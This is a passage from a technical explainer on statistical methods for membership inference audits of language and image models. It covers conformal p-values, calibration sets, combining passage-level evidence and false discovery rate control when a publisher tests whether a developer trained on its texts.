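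Quantile regression worked better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as it had far more non-members to learn from on ImageNet. At an FPR of 0.1%, with equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision on ImageNet was 99.6%, against 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. The precision formula implies that quantile regression caught about 28% of members and LiRA about 8%. On CIFAR-10, where the second model had only 25,000 images, quantile regression's precision was 64%, against 94% for LiRA, which implies that it caught about 0.2% of members and LiRA about 1.5%.

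The two methods also require different knowledge. LiRA works best when the shadow models have the same design as the audited model, though a similar design can work nearly as well. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one standard image network using shadow models of a related design, the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. Quantile regression needs only the audited model's scores and known non-members.

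The compute needed for retraining rises steeply for language models. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack. Their 140-million-parameter model was trained on about 2.8 billion tokens, so training its reference models took about 360 billion tokens. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. Their largest models had about a billion parameters.

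RMIA, an attack from 2024, reduces the retraining needed to as few as one or two reference models by comparing the candidate with many other records. Hayes and colleagues also tried RMIA, but found LiRA more effective on their language models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such attacks for routine audits. Quantile regression avoids this retraining, but gives an auditor only a comparison rate.

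### The impossibility argument

Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference on ordinary data cannot prove that a developer used a particular record to train a production model. Their argument has three premises:

1. To prove use, an auditor must show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is counterfactual: it describes how the model would have behaved if the developer had left out this record.
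3. Nobody outside the developer can sample models from that counterfactual world, so nobody outside can bound the rate.

Proof does seem to require a low error rate, but Zhang and colleagues do not always require a measured one. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word from a short prompt, they accept this as proof that the model was trained on it. They bound the false-positive rate by the number of prompts the auditor tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This bound assumes that the continuations were about equally likely, and they concede that the two numbers are hard to determine in practice. They are persuaded because a model is very unlikely to produce several sentences of an article by luck. A slightly lower loss is much weaker evidence, since an easy text or an unusual training run could also cause it. Without a calculated bound, the auditor therefore needs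 some other strong reason to believe that false accusations are rare.

Zhang and colleagues also relax the premise that the relevant rate is counterfactual. The random marks they recommend do not bound the retraining rate for the mark the publisher drew. In the example with 100 alternatives, that rate was 50.5% for a publisher that drew x. They accept the 1% rate because the draw really happened and could not have influenced a model trained without the mark. They therefore require a probability over a real random event that includes the candidate. The comparison rate would meet this requirement if the candidate were effectively a random draw from the same population as the comparison records. The publisher did not choose its old articles at random, so it would have to argue that they are comparable. Zhang and colleagues examine three ways of finding comparable non-members (newer texts, texts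 from just after the training cutoff and unpublished drafts) and reject all three as general solutions.

The premise about sampling is strongest for commercial models. An outsider doesn't know what else is in the training set and often doesn't know the training procedure. Even an auditor who knew both would have to pay to train new large models. The premise fails for small models and for models whose developers publish the data and the recipe. It also doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. An auditor who cannot sample the counterfactual cannot measure the retraining rate, but might still bound a different rate under a stated assumption. Whether that bound counts as proof depends on how strictly one reads the premise about the counterfactual.

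Zhang and colleagues still see uses for membership inference. Researchers who control the training can test a privacy defence by retraining with and without a record, which lets them measure the retraining rate. Someone searching a model's output for memorised text can use a membership score to narrow the list of candidates before checking them by other means, so a false positive only adds an unnecessary check.

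### What the replies concede

Liu and colleagues accept that a rigorous test of one record is intractable for large models. They reject the comparison rate as evidence about a single record, because the rate can be low on average but much higher in some subgroup. Instead, they ask which records in a large set the developer used, and limit the false discovery rate of the resulting list. Many disputes have this form, including one they cite in which the film company Strike 3 accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 films.

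Their p-values are still probabilities over records with the model held fixed, and their guarantee requires known non-members that resemble the unused candidates. If 5% of a list is false on average, nobody can tell which entries are false. A record like the one in Zhang and colleagues' example could appear on the list after half of all training runs, even while the average share of false entries stayed within its limit. The guarantee in the reply therefore applies only to the list as a whole and not to any particular film.

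For models with an open recipe, an auditor can answer the original question by retraining. Banaei and colleagues did part of this for OLMo 2 1B by repeating one training stage with different documents. But one retrained model gives only one draw from the null distribution. Because of the 1/N limit for an exact test, an auditor would need about 100 retrained models to aim for a false-positive rate of 1%. An auditor who assumed a normal distribution would need fewer, but the result would then depend on that assumption holding in the tail.

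For closed models, which are the subject of most lawsuits, this reply does not refute the premise about sampling. An auditor also cannot simply carry over an error rate from an open model, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a low rate on a model with a known training set, such as Pythia, applies only to that model and those data.

A judge or jury might also accept the comparison rate as good enough for a specific work. People already accept drug tests on a similar basis. A drug test's false-positive rate comes from testing other people, and someone whose medication always triggers the test has a personal rate of 100%, but the test is still useful evidence against a person with no known reason for an unusual result. A publisher that takes this position concedes that its 1% describes comparable novels and not the novel in dispute. The developer can then look for something that sets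 the novel apart, such as how often other websites quote it.

Group thresholds like those Bertran and colleagues propose could make the false-positive rate more relevant to a particular book. For a famous crime novel, a rate of 1% among unused crime novels of similar length and fame is more relevant than a rate of 1% among all unused books. But each group needs its own known non-members, at least 299 for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, and there may not be that many suitable unused novels.

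## A p-value from known non-members

An auditor who settles for the comparison rate can use a conformal p-value, computed from the rank of the candidate's score among the scores of known non-members, called the calibration set. Liu et al. and Niu et al. both base their language model audits on such p-values.

### Ranking the candidate

Suppose that higher scores point towards membership, that the candidate's score is s, and that the auditor has n calibration scores. The conformal p-value is

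p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 known non-members score at least as high as the harbour notice, the notice has a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03.

This p-value is valid if the score of an unused candidate is exchangeable with the calibration scores. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) puts the condition in practical terms: the auditor must select the candidate by the same rule as the known non-members and score them all under the same model. The proof is short enough that Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the equivalent result for predictions "almost obvious":

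1. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so an unused candidate is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to n + 1.
2. A candidate with rank k has k − 1 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is k/(n + 1).
3. The p-value is therefore at most α if k is at most α(n + 1). If m is the largest whole number that does not exceed α(n + 1), this happens with probability m/(n + 1), which is at most α.
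4. If some scores are equal, the formula counts ties with the candidate as though they were above it. That can only raise the p-value, so false accusations become no more likely.

The proof uses only the score's rank, so it holds for loss, Min-K% or a reference ratio. Even random scores would give a valid p-value, though the test would then flag members no more often than non-members. The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. Without it, the 1% of unused articles that outscore all 99 known non-members would have a p-value of zero.

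### How many known non-members a claim needs

With 99 calibration records, the possible p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. No candidate can have a p-value below 0.01, even if the model can reproduce it word for word. Niu and colleagues point out that a test at 0.025 is therefore equivalent to one at 0.02, because no p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03.

To report a p-value of 0.001, an auditor needs at least 999 known non-members. In general, a p-value of α requires at least 1/α − 1 of them. Testing many candidates raises the requirement. If a publisher tests ten thousand articles with a Bonferroni correction at 5%, it needs a p-value of 0.000005 or lower to flag any article, which requires at least 199,999 known non-members. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate instead, can often work with far fewer.

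An auditor could get smaller p-values from the same records by fitting a normal curve to the calibration scores, but those p-values would be extrapolations from the curve, as with offline LiRA.

### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as candidates. If many publishers each drew their own 99 non-members and tested one unused article at the 1% level, about 1% of them would make a false accusation. But if one publisher tests ten thousand articles against a single calibration set, an unlucky set raises the risk of a false accusation for every article at once.

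With 99 calibration records and a limit of 1%, the test flags an article if it outscores all 99. The actual FPR for this calibration set is the share of all comparable non-members that would also outscore them. It exceeds x only if none of the 99 came from the top fraction x of the distribution. For independent draws with continuous scores,

Pr(actual FPR > x) = (1 − x)⁹⁹

Across calibration sets, the actual false-positive rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Its mean is the guaranteed 1%, but 37% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%, and 5% give a rate above about 3%. At 3%, the publisher would falsely flag about 300 of 10,000 unused articles instead of 100.

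*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this result. The actual FPR has a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution, where m is again the largest whole number that does not exceed α(n + 1). With 999 calibration records and a limit of 1%, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), and one audit in twenty has an actual rate above about 1.6%. The spread relative to α is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so halving it for a fixed α takes about four times as many records.

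These figures require independent calibration records, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

A publisher that has fixed its limit in advance can allow for an unlucky sample of known non-members by using a stricter cut-off, as in the Neyman-Pearson method. Vovk gives the exact condition. Suppose the publisher wants 95% confidence that the actual FPR is at most 1%, and accuses the developer when p is at most k/(n + 1). It must choose k so that a binomial variable with n trials and a success probability of 1% has at most a 5% chance of being less than k. With 999 known non-members, the largest such k is 5, so the publisher must use a cut-off of 0.005 instead of 0.01.

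Bates and colleagues go further and correct all p-values at once, so that the auditor can choose the limit later or feed the p-values into another procedure. The correction rests on a simple fact about continuous scores. If an auditor flags everything above the i-th highest calibration score, the actual FPR behaves like the i-th smallest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The steps are:

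1. Choose the acceptable chance δ of an unlucky calibration set, such as 10%.
2. Find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on for all n together.
3. Replace a conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. A p-value of 1 stays at 1.

Many sequences of limits meet this condition. Bates and colleagues prefer sequences that raise small p-values as little as possible, since only small p-values lead to accusations. With 1,000 calibration records and δ = 10%, one such sequence raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value, about 0.001, to 0.0046. A bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise 0.001 to about 0.04.

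The correction reduces power. To reject at 1% after the correction, the publisher needs an original p-value of about 0.004 or less. At the same 90% confidence, Vovk's condition would allow 0.006 for a limit fixed in advance. When Bates and colleagues used conformal p-values to list outliers in real datasets, a version of the correction reduced the share of fraudulent card transactions they found from 68% to 61%, and the share of outliers they found in mammography data from 18% to 6%.

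### Calibrating within groups

A test with valid p-values can still flag some kinds of record too often, as a shared threshold did with arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment. Suppose that 900 of a publisher's 999 known non-members are news reports and 99 are market summaries, whose stock phrases make them easy to predict. If the ten highest scores all belong to market summaries, a test at 1% flags about 10% of unused market summaries and almost no unused news reports. It still flags about 1% of all unused candidates if they have the same mix of records.

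Vovk describes a remedy, which is to rank each candidate only among calibration records of its own kind:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores in the candidate's group that are at least s) / (1 + number of calibration records in the group)

The earlier proof then applies within each group, as long as the auditor assigns records to groups by a rule that does not depend on their calibration scores. But the smallest possible p-value now depends on the size of the group. The 99 market summaries cannot give a p-value below 0.01, even though the publisher has 999 known non-members in total.

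The length of calibration records can matter as much as their subject. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on medical questions and answers, then varied the calibration set without changing any scores. When they calibrated on mostly long answers, the audit detected more members. But in collections where 10% of the records were members, non-members made up, on average, more than the permitted 10% of the records the audit listed as members. Ranking answers only against others of similar length would remove this particular mismatch.

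As with quantile regression, the groups cannot shrink to a single text. Vovk proves a related limit for predicting labels. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method that guarantees its error rate for every individual object must include nearly every possible label in its prediction, unless the same object can recur.

### Why the score must come first

The proof assumes that the auditor applies one fixed scoring rule to the candidate and the calibration records. Suppose instead that the publisher trains a classifier to separate known members from its 99 known non-members, and uses the classifier's output as the score. An unused candidate will then tend to rank too high, because the classifier has learned to give low scores to those 99 articles but not to the candidate. To avoid this, the publisher would have to train the classifier on other non-members and keep the 99 for calibration.

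Choosing among ready-made scores causes a similar problem. Suppose the publisher computes ten p-values for an article, using ten different scores, and reports the smallest. If the ten were independent, an unused article would have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.01 or less:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

Scores from the same model usually overlap, which makes the real inflation smaller, but the publisher cannot assume that it is negligible.

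In *Optimized Conformal Selection*, Bai and Jin (2024) tested a "greedy" way of using conformal p-values to pick items from a pool, in which the analyst tries every candidate score and keeps the one that produces the longest list. They used simulated problems with 11 or 24 candidate scores and five drug-discovery datasets with up to 17 prediction models. The greedy lists contained far more errors than the stated limit allowed.

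An auditor with several scores can repair the p-value in different ways:

- **Correct for the number of scores.** The publisher can multiply the smallest p-value by ten. This is valid however the scores depend on each other, but with 99 calibration records the result can never be below 0.1. It would take 999 records to reach 0.01.
- **Split the data.** The publisher can choose the score on one part of its data and compute the p-value on another. In one of Bai and Jin's versions, half of the calibration records go to choosing the score. With 999 known non-members, about 500 would remain, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.002. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) likewise notes that such splitting is valid but may reduce power.
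- **Choose symmetrically.** The publisher can use a selection rule that would pick the same score if the candidate changed places with any calibration record. The candidate's rank is then still uniform. Bai and Jin build their method on this idea, with further steps to limit errors across a whole list. In all eight of their simulated settings, one version found more true items than the valid alternatives did.

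Splitting has another drawback in a membership audit. To choose the score that detects members best, the publisher needs some known or presumed members, or candidates that it is willing to leave out of the final test, because known non-members can only be used to estimate how often a score raises false alarms.

### Combining the passages of a long document

An auditor can combine several pieces of evidence. This is especially useful for long documents, because a model may retain a clear trace of only a few passages.

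Fisher's method, the classical way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, in large samples with three tested records for every calibration record, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejects a true null 20.5% of the time. Passages from one document add further dependence because they share a topic and a style.

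Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a combination that is much less sensitive to dependence. With equal weights, it converts J p-values into

T = (1/J) × [tan(π(0.5 − p₁)) + … + tan(π(0.5 − p_J))]

combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

If a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, its converted value has a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of independent standard Cauchy values has the same distribution, as does the average of identical ones, so the formula is exact at both extremes of dependence. For cases in between, Liu and Xie prove that the ratio of the actual error rate to the nominal one approaches 1 as the nominal rate approaches zero. Their proof assumes that every pair of the underlying test statistics is jointly normal. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues,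 2021) reaches a similar approximation under weaker assumptions.

The conversion gives small p-values a lot of weight. Suppose a document has eight passages, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. The converted values are 318 and seven zeros, so T is 39.8 and the combined p-value is 0.008. The plain average of the eight p-values is 0.44. A document whose eight passages all have a p-value of 0.4 would look more suspicious by the plain average, but its combined p-value is 0.4. P-values near 1 are converted to large negative values, so a passage with a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 and would cancel the passage with a p-value of 0.001.

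Niu and colleagues use this combination to score documents, but they do not rely on its formula for the final p-value. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split each document into passages and compute several membership scores for each passage, such as perplexity and Min-K%. Use documents of known status to fit a logistic regression that merges these scores into one, then freeze its weights.
2. Rank each passage's merged score among passages from known non-member documents. This gives a p-value for each passage.
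3. Convert the passage p-values with the Cauchy formula and take their average, T, as the document's score. To keep the score stable, move p-values that are extremely close to 0 or 1 slightly inwards first.
4. Rank the document's score among the scores of further known non-member documents, which played no part in the earlier steps. This gives the document's p-value.

The last step, ranking whole documents, makes the error bound hold. The passage p-values are neither independent nor exactly uniform, so the Cauchy formula alone would give only an approximate p-value for the document. Ranking requires only that the scores of calibration documents and of candidate documents not used in training are exchangeable. If the Cauchy formula fits the passage p-values poorly, the audit loses power, but its false-positive rate stays within the limit. Niu and colleagues prove that if the documents are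 only nearly exchangeable, the bound increases by at most the total variation distance from an exchangeable distribution.

The test of the document scores used arXiv papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Pythia's developers trained it on one part of the Pile, a public text collection, and held out another part, so we know whether each paper was in the training data. The test used eight passages of 1,024 tokens from each paper.

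| Document score | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.2% | 8.2% | 0.534 |
| Min-K%, K = 20 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 0.544 |
| Average of merged passage scores | 7.4% | 19.8% | 0.760 |
| Mann–Whitney rank test on passages | 6.4% | 17.2% | 0.755 |
| Cauchy combination | 15.6% | 23.0% | 0.755 |

Replacing the average with the Cauchy combination more than doubled the share of members detected at an FPR of 1%. The gain was much smaller at 5%, and the AUC fell slightly. This pattern fits a method that responds to a few striking passages, and it suits an auditor who must avoid false accusations. The audit still missed 84% of the papers the developers had used.

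The larger improvement in AUC, from about 0.54 to 0.76, had already appeared with plain averaging, so the Cauchy combination cannot explain it. The fitted regression is a more likely source. A regression fitted to labelled documents can pick up any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to training, so it is very important that the calibration documents resemble unused candidates.

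Merging several scores also helped when each text was scored as a single unit, with no passages to combine. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for ten passes over 10,000 synthetic texts from the Cosmopedia collection. At an FPR of 1%, they detected 15.2% of members, against 10.8% for the best of four existing methods. On the medical questions and answers, after two passes of fine-tuning, they detected 53.5%, against 29.3% for the best existing method. These audits also compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor can do only if the earlier model is available.

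The regression needs documents of known status, including members. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply the labels, which seems very unlikely in a lawsuit. They also suggest using older Wikipedia articles and widely used public text collections as presumed members. If some of these labels are wrong, the regression will probably detect fewer members, but the document p-values remain valid because the weights are frozen before the final calibration.

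### A threshold without calibration

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, use the Cauchy formula in a more ambitious way. Their attack, PL-MIA, computes LiRA's likelihood ratio for the candidate and for a set of reference points outside the training data. It converts the difference between the candidate and each reference point into a p-value, using a normal approximation, and combines these p-values into a score T. It then flags the candidate if T is at least

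tan(π(0.5 − α))

which is 31.8 for a nominal FPR of 1%. The auditor therefore needs no further non-members to set the threshold.

The formula would be exact if the pairwise p-values were uniform and independent, but they cannot be independent because every comparison involves the same candidate. In tests on three image datasets, the measured FPR stayed below the nominal level, which is encouraging for those models but does not prove a bound for a new one.

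On the CIFAR-100 image dataset with 254 reference models, PL-MIA detected 16.8% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, compared with 11.6% for LiRA. The reason for this gain is unclear. If the auditor compares every candidate with the same reference points, T rises whenever the candidate's likelihood ratio rises, so PL-MIA and LiRA must rank the candidates in the same order. The gain would then have to come from some other difference, such as drawing new reference points for each candidate. The advantage disappears with few reference models. With four, the standard version of PL-MIA detected 0.01% of members at the same FPR and LiRA detected 3.7%, which makes PL-MIA a poor fit for large language models.

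An auditor who has the reference points could instead rank the candidate's likelihood ratio among theirs. This would give a conformal p-value, with a proven bound on the false-positive rate if the candidate and the reference points are exchangeable. A test at the 0.01% level would need at least 9,999 reference points. PL-MIA's formula can set that threshold with far fewer, but it relies on the Cauchy approximation.

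## Lists of suspected records and the false discovery rate

A publisher that tests thousands of articles usually wants a list of the ones the developer used. If R is the number of records on such a list and V is the number of those that are non-members, then

false share of the list = V/R, or zero if the list is empty

false discovery rate (FDR) = expected value of the false share

The expectation is an average over repeated audits, each with new calibration records and new candidates. Liu and colleagues call the same quantity the "false identification rate."

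### Three ways to count errors

Suppose the publisher tests 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 200. Its list names 100 articles, and eight of them are non-members, so 8% of the list is false. The FPR is 1%, because the test flagged eight of the 800 unused articles. Statisticians also use the family-wise error rate, the probability that a list contains any false entry. By that standard this audit failed, however many of its entries are correct. A Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, but the test then detects fewer members.

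Like precision, the false share depends heavily on how many candidates are members. If the developer used none of them, the false share is 100% whenever the list is not empty, so the FDR is the chance that the audit lists anything. A publisher with a 10% FDR target therefore accepts up to a 10% chance of accusing a developer that used none of its articles.

The FDR is also an average, so the share of false entries can vary widely between lists. A procedure with an FDR of 10% might produce lists that are always about 10% wrong, or it might produce nine perfect lists and a tenth on which every entry is false. Within a single list, the weakest entries are usually the least reliable. If a list of 100 has ten false entries, one might be among the 60 strongest and nine among the 40 weakest, where the false share would be 22.5%. The bound does not guarantee that any particular entry is correct,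 and it does not apply to a part of the list that someone selects later. For example, a publisher that sues over the five most valuable books on its list cannot use the bound to claim that, on average, at most 10% of those five are wrong.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The usual way to limit the FDR is a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. For m candidates and a target q, it has three steps:

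1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with the limit kq/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and list every record up to and including that rank.

Here are ten invented p-values, like those a publisher might get by comparing ten suspected records with 999 known non-members. The target false discovery rate is 10%, so the limit at rank k is k × 0.10/10, or k × 0.01.

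| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | No | 0.122 |
| 6 | 0.180 | 0.06 | No | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.320 | 0.07 | No | 0.457 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.08 | No | 0.638 |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | No | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | No | 0.930 |

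Rank 4 is the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so the publisher lists the first four articles. The list includes the article at rank 3, even though its p-value exceeds its limit. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would list only the first two articles, and ten separate tests at 10% would flag the first five.

The last column gives each record's adjusted p-value, which is the smallest target false discovery rate at which the procedure would list that record. To calculate it, the auditor multiplies each p-value by m and divides by its rank, then replaces the result with the smallest result further down the table if that is lower. An adjusted p-value of 0.093 does not mean that the article has a 9.3% chance of being a non-member.

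To see why the limits have this form, suppose first that the length of the list, k, is fixed. A non-member gets onto the list if its p-value is at most kq/m, which has a probability of at most kq/m. Once there, it makes up 1/k of the list. It therefore adds at most q/m to the expected false share. If m₀ of the candidates are non-members, together they add at most

FDR ≤ q × m₀/m

The real length of the list depends on the p-values, so a full proof must also deal with the way they vary together.

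Because the limits depend on the whole set of candidates, the choice of candidates affects which articles are listed. Suppose the publisher adds ten articles that the model can reproduce word for word, each with a p-value of 0.001. With 20 candidates, the article with a p-value of 0.061 moves from rank 5 to rank 15. Its limit rises from 0.05 to 15 × 0.10/20 = 0.075, so it joins the list, although the evidence about it has not changed. The bound still holds for the longer list, because the ten certain members reduce the proportion of errors. But the developer could reasonably object that adding them let the publisher list articles with weaker evidence. The publisher can avoid this objection by fixing the candidates in advance and leaving out articles whose use nobody disputes.

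### One calibration set for all candidates

The candidates' p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. This same dependence made Fisher's method unreliable. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of any two unused candidates have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration records. With 99 records, the correlation is about 0.01, which is tiny for one pair but can matter across thousands of candidates.

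The dependence created by a shared calibration set does not threaten the bound. When low calibration scores give one unused article a small p-value, other articles tend to get small p-values too, so the list tends to be longer and the false entry makes up a smaller share of it. Dependence would threaten the bound if false entries tended to appear on short lists, where each makes up a large share.

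This pattern is called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines p-values as PRDS if raising the p-value of one non-member never makes it less likely that the p-values as a whole are large. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the Benjamini-Hochberg bound holds under PRDS. Bates and colleagues later proved that conformal p-values with a shared calibration set are PRDS if the scores are continuous and the unused candidates are independent of each other and of the calibration records.

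Niu and colleagues prove the bound for language-model audits under a somewhat weaker condition, which allows dependence between documents. The scores of the calibration documents and all the unused candidates must be jointly exchangeable, conditional on the members' scores. This is still a stronger condition than a single valid p-value requires. Suppose the candidates include forty versions of one agency story and the calibration set consists of unrelated articles. Each version on its own might be exchangeable with the calibration articles, but the forty scores rise and fall together, so joint exchangeability fails and the theorem does not cover the list.

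The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as it does for a single p-value. A publisher worried about an unlucky calibration set can run the procedure on the corrected p-values that Bates and colleagues designed.

Weighting the known non-members to improve the calibration can remove the favourable dependence. An auditor might use weights when the non-members differ from the candidates, for example giving long articles more weight if the non-members include too few of them. Liu and colleagues suggest such weighting as future work. But Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, found that weighted p-values are not PRDS in general. The property is likely to fail when the scores and the weights are negatively correlated. The usual proof that the FDR of the list is controlled then no longer applies, even if each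 weighted p-value is valid on its own.

### When the calibration set is too small

A small calibration set can prevent the procedure from listing anything. Suppose the publisher has 99 known non-members, 1,000 candidates and a target of 10%. No p-value can be below 0.01. The limit at rank k is k × 0.10/1,000, which does not reach 0.01 until k is 100. The list must therefore contain at least 100 articles or none. It could consist of 100 articles with a p-value of 0.01, or of 200 with p-values of 0.02 or less, and so on. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, give the general rule:

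shortest possible list = m / ((n + 1) × q), rounded up

For 1,000 candidates and a target of 10%, this gives:

| Known non-members | Smallest p-value | Shortest possible list |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 499 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Suppose the developer used 50 of the 1,000 articles, and all 50 outscore every known non-member. With 99 known non-members, about ten of the 950 unused articles will also outscore them all. About 60 articles then share the smallest possible p-value, which is too few for any to be listed, so the publisher's list is empty even though the score separated the members almost perfectly. If there were 999 known non-members and the 50 members still outscored them all, the list would have about 55 entries, roughly five of them false.

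Deng and Fu study a partial remedy. If no scores are tied, a conformal p-value has the form k/(n + 1) for some whole number k. The auditor replaces it with a random number between (k − 1)/(n + 1) and k/(n + 1), drawn separately for each candidate. Deng and Fu prove that the new p-values are valid and PRDS under joint exchangeability, so the Benjamini-Hochberg bound still holds. They also give a version for tied scores.

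The gain from randomisation can be small. By Deng and Fu's formulas, the publisher with 60 articles at the smallest p-value would have a 60% chance of listing something, but the average list would have only about three entries, selected by the random draws. They conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration sample.

Giving the smallest random numbers to the articles with the highest scores leaves the length of the list unchanged but can invalidate the guarantee. Deng and Fu simulated 1,000 candidates, half of them non-members, with 19 calibration records and a target FDR of 5%. The FDR was about 2.5% with independent draws, but when they assigned the draws by score, it was 31% in one setting and 36% in another. They had chosen an unfavourable case, in which all the true positives had almost the same score and some non-members scored higher. An auditor who does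 not know how the members' scores are distributed cannot rule out such a case.

### Calibrating on surrogate models

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, applied these ideas to image classifiers. Their method, MIAFdR, can use the scores of existing attacks. It needs auxiliary images from the same distribution as the private training data, and surrogate models, which are shadow models under another name. In its basic version it works as follows:

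1. Split the auxiliary images into two parts, and train several surrogate models on random samples from one part.
2. Collect the surrogates' outputs on images they were trained on and on some images from the other part. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
3. Convert the classifier's estimate f that an output comes from a non-member into a conformity score, λ log(f/(1 − f)) + (1 − λ)f, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image looks like a non-member.
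4. Calculate this score for the surrogates' outputs on the remaining auxiliary images. These are the calibration scores.
5. Calculate the score for the audited model's output on each candidate, and rank it among the calibration scores to get a p-value. Here low scores point towards membership.
6. Calculate the adjusted p-values, and list the candidates for which they are at or below the target.

The last step, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, takes almost no time. For 7,000 candidates, it added 0.01 seconds to the 138 seconds the underlying attack took.

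Zhao and colleagues combined the method with LiRA, using 64 shadow models on CIFAR-10. When half of the candidates were non-members and the target FDR was 15%, they measured an FDR of 14.5%, which they describe as close to the guarantee. But their theorem gives a tighter bound, the target multiplied by the share of non-members, which is 7.5% here. The measured rate was almost twice that. They repeated the evaluation only ten times, so sampling error may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that one of the theorem's assumptions failed.

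The assumption most likely to fail is that the calibration scores and an unused candidate's score are exchangeable. The theorem assumes that the images are exchangeable, which is plausible if they come from the same collection. But the p-value compares scores, and in the procedure above the calibration scores come from surrogate models while the candidate's score comes from the audited model. If the developer trained the audited model on more images or for longer than the surrogates, it may be more confident about every image, including those it wasn't trained on. Unused candidates will then score more like members than the calibration images do, and their p-values will be too small.

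Pooling the surrogates' outputs can also make p-values too small. If ten surrogates each score 99 calibration images, the method has 990 calibration scores, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. But if the surrogates largely agree, the 990 scores contain little more information than 99, and an unused image still has about a 1% chance of looking more like a member than all 99 images. The dependence between candidates is less well understood in this setting too. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), which combines calibration scores from models with overlapping training data, does not claim that the resulting p-values satisfy PRDS, because nobody has proved it.

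An auditor can avoid these problems by using the surrogates only to build the score. The auditor can then run the remaining auxiliary images through the audited model and compute the calibration scores from its outputs. This requires some extra queries but no further training. The auditor must separately establish that these images were not in the audited model's training data.

Zhao and colleagues also tried surrogates whose architecture differed from the audited model's. They report that the attack remained accurate, but accuracy is weak evidence about the FDR, because a surrogate can rank images usefully while giving scores that are systematically higher or lower than the audited model's.

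### Estimating how many candidates are members

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to the target multiplied by the share of candidates that are non-members. If the developer used half of the candidates, a target of 10% limits the FDR to 5%, which is stricter than the publisher asked for. If the publisher knew the share of non-members, it could multiply every p-value by that share before running the procedure. This would raise the limit to 10% and usually lengthen the list.

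An auditor can estimate the share of non-members among the candidates from the p-values. Non-members' p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' cluster near 0, so nearly all the p-values close to 1 should belong to non-members. Among 1,000 non-members, about 50 would have a p-value above 0.95. If only 30 of 1,000 candidates do, about 30/50, or 60%, of the candidates are non-members.

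The statistician John Storey proposed an estimate of this kind in 2002:

estimated share of non-members = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

In the table of ten p-values, three are above 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is (1 + 3)/(10 × 0.5), or 80%. Multiplying the fifth p-value by 0.8 reduces it from 0.061 to 0.049, within its limit of 0.05, so the list grows from four articles to five. Some members also have p-values above 0.5, which tends to make the estimate too high and the list too short.

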